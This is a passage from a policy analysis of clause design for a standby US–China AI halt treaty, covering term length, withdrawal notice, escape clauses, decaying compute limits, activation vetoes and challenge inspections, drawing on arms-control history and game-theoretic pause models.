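The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty had an unusual time limit. Article X required a conference after 25 years, at which a majority of the parties would decide whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. They had no option to let it end at that point. The United States and Russia could not be caught unprepared by a deadline, as they later would be with New START.

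The deadline still gave the countries without nuclear weapons some leverage. In May 1995 the parties agreed to an indefinite extension without a vote, as part of a package that included stronger five-yearly reviews and a commitment to finish a comprehensive test ban treaty by 1996. Negotiators finished that treaty on time, but it has never entered into force. Many of the same countries have complained since then that the nuclear powers do too little to disarm, and now have no extension to bargain with.

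North Korea's use of the withdrawal clause in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty shows how a notice period can both work and fail. Article X requires three months' notice, not the six that Finke gives. North Korea gave notice in March 1993, and the three months gave American diplomats time to persuade it to suspend the withdrawal in June, one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving and claimed that it owed only the one remaining day of notice. Its claim was dubious, and many states still do not accept that it has left. But the negotiators in 1968 had not specified whether a suspended notice period must restart.

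Arms control treaties have fairly short notice periods compared with other treaties. Finke recommends four months for an AI agreement and places this at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in an earlier study. New START and the nonproliferation treaty require only three months.

### Why survival does not settle the matter

The 1972 agreements show why nobody can judge a clause by how long treaties containing it last. The negotiators put a time limit on the offensive weapons agreement, where they disagreed about fair shares, but not on the missile defense agreement, where they mostly agreed. The missile defense agreement lasted longer, but it might have done so whatever its term.

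In an invented example, rival states sign 100 treaties, half on easy subjects and half on hard ones. Without a time limit, 80 percent of the easy treaties and 30 percent of the hard ones would last 20 years. Renewed treaties count as lasting. The states attach time limits to 10 of the easy treaties and 40 of the hard ones. The table shows what a researcher who ignored difficulty would find.

| True effect of a time limit on a treaty's chance of lasting | Treaties without a time limit that last | Treaties with a time limit that last |
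|---|---|---|
| None | 70 percent | 40 percent |
| Raises it by 10 points | 70 percent | 50 percent |
| Raises it by 20 points | 70 percent | 60 percent |

Time limits look harmful in every row, even when they help a great deal. To see their real effect, a researcher would have to compare treaties of similar difficulty, and difficulty is hard to measure without looking at how the treaties turned out.

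Another selection effect is that some treaties exist only because of their time limits. Suppose time limits don't affect whether a given treaty survives, but states would never have signed 30 of the 40 hard treaties without one. Without time limits, states would sign only the other 70 treaties, and 46 of those, or 66 percent, would last. With time limits, 55 of 100 last. Time limits therefore lower the survival rate but increase the number of lasting treaties. Much of the case for the Interim Agreement rests on this effect, since Congress would probably not have accepted its unequal numbers permanently.

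### What larger studies find

Kucik and Reinhardt (2008), in *Does Flexibility Promote Cooperation?*, tried to correct for this problem in a statistical study of antidumping duties, which governments may impose on goods sold at unfairly low prices. A country needs its own law and procedures to use these duties, so only some countries have this flexibility. A government may pass such a law because it plans to open its markets, so Kucik and Reinhardt modeled the decision to adopt the law together with its consequences. After this correction, countries that could use antidumping duties were more likely to join the World Trade Organization, accepted tighter limits on their tariffs, and charged lower tariffs in practice.

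This is good evidence that flexibility can bring deeper commitments, at least in trade. The result is a little surprising, because in Rosendorff and Milner's model governments overuse a clause that carries no penalty. Perhaps having to investigate and prove injury to a domestic industry is penalty enough. The finding does not transfer easily to weapons or AI, where a breach is much harder to undo.

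Human rights treaties provide evidence on who uses escape clauses. Some let a government suspend certain rights during an emergency if it formally notifies the other parties, which is called derogation. *Emergency and Escape* (Hafner-Burton, Helfer and Fariss, 2011) compared derogations with states of emergency worldwide from 1976 to 2007. Governments that had to answer to voters and independent courts were the most likely to derogate. Following the procedure let them show voters and courts that the suspension was lawful and temporary. Governments that were less accountable at home were more likely to declare an emergency without notifying the other parties.

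An escape clause in an AI halt could have the same lopsided effect. An American president might need to use it formally, because companies and members of Congress would sue or complain if the government ignored a ratified treaty. Chinese leaders face no comparable pressure. A clause meant to make exceptions public might therefore reveal only American ones, unless inspectors could find the Chinese ones themselves. Putin suspended New START publicly, but a government that wanted to hide a training run would not announce a suspension.

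Neither study measures how long treaties last or covers agreements that limit weapons. Findings from trade also provide little evidence about withdrawal clauses in such agreements, because a country that leaves a trade agreement mostly harms itself.

### The finding that would change the verdict

The arms control cases suggest that time limits help rivals sign terms that one of them thinks unfair, and that agreements of unlimited duration are more likely to stay in force after one party has lost interest. The conclusion about unlimited duration depends heavily on the ABM Treaty in the 1980s, and on a guess about what would have happened if the treaty had come up for renewal in 1987.

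The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty may have survived the Reagan years because it had no end date. Historians could test this guess against the records of Reagan's officials, which should show whether they considered leaving the treaty and what stopped them. If they would have let it lapse but were unwilling to announce a withdrawal, the missing end date did save it, and a halt treaty should not have one either. If they stayed because Congress would not fund a missile shield or because the technology was not ready, they would probably have renewed a five-year treaty too. The case for an unlimited term would then lose its best example, and a halt treaty with a time limit would look no more fragile than one without.

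## What the problems of an AI halt imply for each clause

An AI halt presents all six problems that rational design theory lists, and they favor different clauses. A government unsure how dangerous AI is will want terms it can change, while one that expects its rival to cheat will want terms that are hard to escape.

### The cooperation problem

Uncertainty about the state of the world is severe. Scher and colleagues (2025) noted that independent experts' median dates for AI that automates AI research ranged from 2028 to 2033. Estimates of the danger vary at least as much. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models a pause between two AI powers. Its main version assumes that unrestrained development has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, a figure taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group. The paper also reports results for 25 percent.

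Koremenos and colleagues make three conjectures about this kind of uncertainty. F1 predicts flexible terms. C2 predicts centralization, because states gain by pooling what they know, as they do with scientific work in Antarctica. V3 predicts that individual states will keep more control, usually through a veto, because risk-averse governments want to be able to block outcomes they cannot foresee.

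Flexible terms do not reduce uncertainty about behavior. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) treats this uncertainty as a key issue, asking whether anyone could verify a moratorium and whether states would accept the monitoring required. Large training runs are much easier to monitor than research because they need so many chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff and concede that a new approach to AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers. C1, the conjecture that centralization increases with uncertainty about behavior, supports a shared inspectorate. But inspections also reveal information, and Gan cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness it requires can threaten a state's security.

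Governments are also unsure of one another's preferences. Finke's proposal assumes that its signatories fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s. The fear of nuclear war helped persuade states to admit nuclear inspectors, and President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of the Cuban missile crisis leading to one at one in three or more. Nobody knows whether Xi Jinping or an American president has a similar fear of AI. Finke suggests surveying AI experts in both countries as a simple first step.

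Koremenos and colleagues suggest that membership rules can reveal what states want if joining is a burden that only a sincere state would accept. New members of the World Trade Organization, for example, must first change their domestic economic rules. A standby treaty is poorly suited to this because joining requires almost nothing of a state while the treaty is dormant. A government that never meant to stop training could sign as readily as one that meant to. Duties that apply before a halt, such as registering chips and admitting inspectors, would make a signature more informative and also help prepare for the halt.

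The distribution problem comes from the American lead, and the two sides might not agree on who would gain. Scher and colleagues list giving up that lead as a drawback of the agreement they propose. Their limit on training is below the scale that companies in both countries already use, so an advantage in larger training runs would matter much less.

Only a few states matter, at least at first. By F3, this makes flexible terms easier to operate. It also affects who governs. V2 is the conjecture that states which contribute more to an institution get more control over it, as the permanent members of the UN Security Council did. The United States and China would contribute most of what a halt needs by restraining themselves.

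The incentive to cheat favors different terms than uncertainty does. Under conjecture C4, centralization increases with the severity of the enforcement problem. Even a weak central body may help. Koremenos and colleagues cite the legal scholar Eric Posner, who showed that courts can support promises even when they can tell only that an agreement existed, not who broke it. Both parties' reputations suffer if the agreement collapses, so each has some reason to keep it. Supporters of strict terms would also make withdrawal burdensome, which none of the sixteen conjectures covers.

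These remedies can undermine each other. Letting China buy more advanced chips would be an obvious way to compensate it for halting while it is behind. This could solve the distribution problem, but it would make the enforcement problem worse. In Gan's model, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. If the follower has as many chips as the leader, it needs only 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

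### Why a halt becomes harder to keep

In Gan's model, both countries stop advancing their AI systems and continue safety research, but either can secretly resume development. The other country then has a limited time to notice and respond before the cheater gains a decisive advantage. The shorter that time, the more monitoring is needed to deter cheating. Each country will pay for monitoring only up to the amount it gains from the pause, so the pause holds as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than that.

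The time to respond shrinks because chips keep accumulating. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that quadrupling the computation used for research doubles the speed of that research. After two years, computing power is 16 times as large, and secret research by the follower would run four times as fast. The follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 5.74 months, although neither side has broken the agreement. Once the catch-up time is below 6.89 months, the monitoring costs more than the pause is worth.

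| Version of the model | How long the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 months |
| Both countries also commit to matching, verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It cannot hold even at the start |

These dates depend on assumed payoffs and an illustrative scenario, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than the specific months. The model also leaves out the harm that intrusive inspection might do to a country's security, and including it would shorten the pause. Even when a pause is possible, both countries racing is also a stable outcome.

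Gan compares the result with Plan A, which Larsen and colleagues published at the AI Futures Project in 2026 and which is the closest of that year's proposals to a standby agreement. In Plan A, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. They pause frontier development in 2035, when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. During the pause, inspectors count chips and audit data centers, and companies may train models only in audited facilities. The six years between agreement and pause resemble a dormant stage, although the pause starts when AI reaches a level of capability rather than when an emergency occurs. The five-year pause is almost twice as long as the longest in the table.

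Dormancy probably makes this problem worse. If two countries waited two years and then froze the same gap in capability, the follower's catch-up time would be under six months on the first day of the halt, by Gan's figures. The danger might also be greater by then, so governments might pay more for monitoring. Still, a standby treaty that let chips accumulate without limit would be harder to keep once activated than one that took effect at signing.

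### How an exact limit goes out of date

The faster algorithms improve, the sooner a fixed training limit goes out of date. Scher and colleagues use a threefold yearly gain, taken from an estimate by Ho and colleagues, but that figure is an average over an uneven history. The transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed for a given performance by a factor of 7.2, about as much as two years of ordinary progress. Five years at the usual rate would bring a 243-fold gain, and one more invention as large as the transformer would raise it to about 1,750-fold.

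Any forecast should therefore allow for a wide range. The table shows how the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP would change over a five-year dormant stage at three rates. The threefold rate is the historical estimate, and the other two are assumptions chosen to show how much the rate matters. The last column gives the time that 16 Nvidia H100 chips, the largest cluster the draft allows outside monitored facilities, would need to reach the adjusted limit at full speed.

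| Yearly gain in efficiency | Effective computation allowed after five years, relative to signing | Limit that would restrict training as much as 10^24 did at signing | Time for 16 chips to reach that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 32 times | 3.1 × 10^22 | 23 days |
| 3 times | 243 times | 4.1 × 10^21 | 3 days |
| 6 times | 7,776 times | 1.3 × 10^20 | About 2 hours |

At signing, the same 16 chips would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. Five years later, at the threefold rate, someone could match that run in three days on uninspected machines, if the chips had enough memory. The draft also leaves runs below 10^22 FLOP unregulated. A run just under that limit would match the originally forbidden 10^24 FLOP run after about 4.2 years at the threefold rate, or about 2.6 years at the sixfold rate.

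The draft restricts research on algorithms, which would slow this decay if the restriction worked. The restriction would not apply while the treaty was dormant, so the number would go out of date fastest then.

### Predictions for each clause

The table shows what the theory predicts, how well the evidence supports it, and what the two drafts do. The assessments of the evidence are judgments based on the case studies, treaty samples and arms control history.

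| Clause | Prediction | Conjecture | Evidence | Finke | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Term of the dormant treaty | Long or unlimited, with regular reviews | F1 favors a time limit, but a veto under V3 can replace it | Weak | No dormant stage | No dormant stage |
| Length of an activated halt | A fixed first term | F1 and F2 | Fair for treaties in general, weak for rivals | Five years, with a possible two more | Unlimited, with a review every three years |
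| What happens if the parties do nothing | Unclear | V3, which supports either rule | Almost none | The halt lapses | The halt continues |
| Escape clause | None for large training runs; a central body grants exceptions | F1 predicts an escape clause, but the enforcement problem counts against it | Fair that F1 fails here | None | None, but the technical body can grant exceptions |
| Notice period | Longer than in most arms control treaties | None directly | Weak | 4 months | 12 months |
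| Updating the limits | A central body proposes frequent changes | F1 and C2 | Fair for uncertainty in general, none for limits that change this fast | The cap rises in steps | The technical body can change limits at once, for 30 days |
| Veto over activation | The United States and China each have one | V2 and V3 | Fair, from a few cases | No activation step | No activation step, but each has a veto over later decisions |
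| Obligation, precision and delegation | Binding duties, exact but adjustable numbers, and delegation of fact-finding but not punishment | C1, C2 and C4 | Good for fact-finding, mixed for enforcement | Binding cap; a new body proposes how to relax it | Binding and mostly exact; weak delegation for the two leaders |

### How long the treaty and the halt last

The case for putting an expiry date on the dormant treaty is weak, although F1 implies one. An expiry date protects a government from being stuck in a treaty that turns out badly through bad luck, but a government that can veto activation already has that protection while the treaty is dormant. The postwar aviation agreements, which required unanimous approval of fares, are a precedent for protecting governments with a veto.

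An expiry date could also fall just before or during a halt. If the parties to Plan A had given their 2029 agreement Finke's five-year term, counted from signing, it would have expired in 2034, a year before the pause began. His two-year extension would have carried it only to 2036, one year into a five-year pause. A long or unlimited term with a review every few years fits the dormant stage better, and a government that wanted to leave could still use the withdrawal clause.

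For the activated halt, the prediction of a fixed first term rests on firmer evidence, because treaties on uncertain subjects tend to have time limits, though the test results are much weaker for rivals limiting a military technology. Gan's model adds a problem that neither F1 nor F2 covers, which is that a five-year term commits the parties to keep halting after monitoring may have become too expensive. The parties should therefore choose the length of the halt and the growth of their chip stocks together. If the stocks stopped growing, secret research would not speed up and the time to respond would stay roughly constant.

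Neither draft stops chips from accumulating. Scher and colleagues' draft would track new chips and monitor their use. They also considered having the parties dismantle existing chips and the factories that make them. They estimate that a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against this so that people could keep using existing AI, which is reasonable for a treaty that takes effect at once. For a standby treaty, a cap on new chips that applied only on activation might be an acceptable middle course.

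The default at the end of a term matters at least as much as the term's length. Suppose that at each renewal date the American and Chinese governments each have an 80 percent chance of wanting to continue, and that each decides independently. If the halt lapses unless both agree to renew it, it has a 64 percent chance of surviving each date. If it continues unless both agree to end it, the chance is 96 percent. After three dates, the chances are about 26 percent and 88 percent. The 96 and 88 percent figures are somewhat too high, since a government that wanted to end the halt could withdraw even if the other wanted to continue.

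V3 does not settle which default the two governments would choose, because either rule gives each of them a veto. A government that fears being trapped in a halt wants a veto over continuing it, while one that fears a rival's return to training wants a veto over ending it. The fear of being trapped is probably stronger before a crisis, so negotiators should expect pressure for Finke's rule, under which the halt lapses unless both governments agree to continue it.

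### Exceptions and withdrawal

An escape clause for large training runs is unlikely, whatever F1 implies. Uncertainty did not make escape clauses more common in the 2005 treaty sample, and arms control treaties seldom have them. In an AI halt, a lawful exception for one side could also easily provoke the other to restart development. In Gan's model, a government restarts if it detects its rival's advance in time and recovering its position is worth the added danger.

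The draft by Scher and colleagues lets its technical body authorize runs above the limit for purposes such as safety evaluations, medical technology and self-driving vehicles, instead of including an escape clause. The United States and China can each veto the body's decisions. No government can therefore excuse itself, which removes the main danger of an escape clause, but a government in trouble depends on its rival's consent.

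If the parties did want an escape clause, they would have to attach a penalty that deters casual use, as in Rosendorff and Milner's trade model. A financial penalty probably would not be enough when a training run might bring a lasting lead, but a requirement to share the result might be. A government that needed a large model to defend against cyberattacks could train it in a monitored facility and give its partner a copy, so that it gained the defense but not the lead. The United States and Japan likewise expect to share the findings of their joint missile defense research.

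Under Scher and colleagues' draft, a party gains access to a model it did not train only if the owner agrees. This rule protects trade secrets and keeps a dangerous model from spreading to a second government. Sharing models would therefore suit defensive systems better than general-purpose ones.

The two drafts differ most clearly on how much notice a departing state must give. Finke imagines a country outside the agreement that obtains enough chips to train at the permitted limit and starts building data centers for them. Members would need time to stay ahead of it. The fastest planned gigawatt-scale data center would take 12 months to build, and the fastest completed frontier facility took about four months. Finke therefore recommends four months' notice. He adds that construction might get faster and that his reasoning assumes members cannot reliably foresee or prevent an outsider's expansion.

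That is a reason for a notice period short enough for a member to react to an outsider. The 12 months that Scher and colleagues require are meant instead to protect the members that stay. Both purposes are legitimate, but a single notice period serves them badly. With 12 months' notice, a member in Finke's scenario might still be waiting to resume eight months after the outsider's data center was ready.

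By Gan's figures, a follower that resumed training on the first day of the pause would need 12 months to reach the frozen frontier. Four months' notice would therefore give the remaining states 16 months in all, and 12 months' notice would give them 24. Two years into the pause, the totals would fall to less than 10 months and about 18 months. These totals are optimistic, because a departing state can improve its algorithms and collect data during the notice period.

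Other treaties offer precedents across the whole range and beyond it:

- The Biological Weapons Convention requires three months' notice.

- The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons requires 12. A withdrawal has no effect while the departing state is at war.
- The Paris Agreement on climate change requires a year, and no party could give notice during its first three years.

The rules on war and on the first three years are more useful to a halt than the numbers. Negotiators could likewise bar states from giving notice during the first year after activation, when panic would be greatest. The wartime rule is a weaker precedent than it looks, because no state with nuclear weapons has signed the prohibition treaty, so the rule has never bound a state with much reason to break it.

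A treaty could also use two notice periods. A member would normally have to give 12 months' notice, but could leave after four months if inspectors confirmed that an outsider was building the capacity Finke describes. Better still, the members could agree to raise the cap together in that case, so that nobody had to leave in order to respond. The theory is little help in choosing among these options, because no conjecture covers notice and nobody has tested whether uncertainty makes notice periods longer or shorter.

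### Changing the limits

Because of uncertainty about AI, the treaty will very likely include a way to revise its numbers, as both F1 and C2 predict. An early draft, Miotti and Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), already had one. Article 3 states that the thresholds are imperfect and that the parties will need to lower them as algorithms improve.

The procedure for revising the limits matters more than the power to revise them. Under the 30-day rule in the draft by Scher and colleagues, an emergency change lapses unless the United States and China both approve it, so either can restore an outdated limit by doing nothing. The same draft lets the technical body test models trained within the limits to see how much capability a given amount of computation now produces. These tests provide good information, but either government can ignore it when deciding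 whether to approve a change.

A standby treaty could make reductions the default, lowering the limit by two-thirds every year unless both powers agreed to a different number. This schedule would not require an accurate forecast. If efficiency grew sixfold a year, the limit after five years would allow 32 times the original effective computation, compared with 7,776 times under a fixed limit. If efficiency only doubled each year, the limit after five years would be about 7.6 times stricter than the parties intended.

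A limit that is too strict is easier to correct, since both governments would want to correct it once the halt began. It would still do some harm, because after five years the limit would be about 4 × 10^21 FLOP. A small laboratory could reach that in days, so many universities and hospitals would need permission for ordinary work. The falling limit would restrict nobody while the treaty was dormant, so governments might accept a schedule then that they would never accept in a crisis.

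The treaty could also define the limit by what an AI system can do. Finke mentions systems that can copy themselves without human help or carry out cyberattacks at a given level. Such a rule would not go out of date as algorithms improved. But developers might disguise a system's abilities, and Scher and colleagues, who would prefer this kind of limit, point out that before a system is trained, nobody can confidently predict what it will be able to do. A capability rule works better as a reason to activate the halt than as a limit during it.

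### Who can start the halt

V2 and V3 together predict that Washington and Beijing will each demand a veto over activation. The two states would contribute most of the restraint, and neither can foresee how a halt would affect it. This is one of the safer predictions, because it also fits how powerful states behave in the Security Council. V1, the conjecture that each member has less control as membership grows, implies that other members will probably have no veto.

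A veto can delay a halt or prevent it. The two governments would have to agree that an emergency existed while each suspected the other of exaggerating or hiding it. After an accident in an American laboratory, Chinese leaders might vote for a halt that American leaders refused, and the reverse could happen after an accident in a Chinese laboratory.

An objective trigger would reduce these disputes only if the parties chose it carefully. The AI Risk Repository, a public database that Finke cites, listed 370 AI incidents in 2025, 211 of them attributed to malicious actors. A trigger that responded to any reported incident would have fired about once a day. Finke also warns that someone who wanted to keep restrictions in place could cause incidents deliberately. A government that was behind in AI would have a motive to do the same to start a halt. Plan A avoids this problem by pausing when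 AI reaches a set level of capability, though the parties would still have to agree on when that had happened.

Neither draft treaty has an activation step, but the 30-day rule that Scher and colleagues apply to training limits could supply one. The technical body would order a halt when agreed signs of danger appeared, and the halt would end after 30 days unless both powers confirmed it. Either power could still veto the halt, but only after training had stopped and inspectors had started work. A false alarm would stop training for a month, and three in a year would stop it for a quarter of the year, so the parties would probably want to limit how often the technical body could order a halt.

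The halt would also have to work on the first day. Article 4 of Miotti and Wasil's draft requires states to build and test the means to detect and stop AI development quickly. A duty like this might provide most of a standby treaty's value. A government that had never rehearsed a shutdown might need most of the 30 days to find out which data centers it had to inspect.

### How binding, precise and delegated each duty should be

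The right level of legal hardness varies by clause. The duties that make a halt possible, such as registering chips and admitting inspectors, can be fully binding from the start because they do not depend on forecasts about AI. The ban on large training runs can also be binding, but it should not take effect until the halt is activated. The size limit can be exact as long as it can be adjusted. The ban on research toward superintelligence will have to stay vague, and the parties should appoint someone to interpret it.

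The evidence for delegating fact-finding is stronger than the evidence for delegating enforcement. In the 2001 case studies, conjectures based on uncertainty did much better than those based on the enforcement problem. Governments are therefore more likely to accept a body that counts chips than one that punishes violations. Finke's agreement delegates even less, since its new organization only makes proposals.

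The draft by Scher and colleagues follows this pattern for the two leading powers. The technical body receives every country's declarations and must pass them all, unfiltered, to the United States and China. Both also run their own verification, so either can check the body's work if it distrusts it. Members must protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum. This matters most for research, because a worried colleague might notice a secret project with a few scientists that satellites would miss.

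Its greatest weakness is the challenge inspection, a search of a suspected site at short notice. A country must open the site within 24 hours, but only after the United States and China have both approved the inspection. Each can therefore block any search of its own territory, where searches matter most to the other. Scher and colleagues modeled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives every party the right to request an inspection of any site in another member's territory.

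A standby treaty could let each power order a few inspections a year that the other could not block. Scher and colleagues' proposal already caps challenge inspections at 20 a year in any one country, so the change to its text would be small. V3 implies that both governments would resist such inspections, because a search might expose military secrets as well as forbidden training. They might accept them more readily if the inspectors came from a third country and reported only whether a forbidden run was under way.
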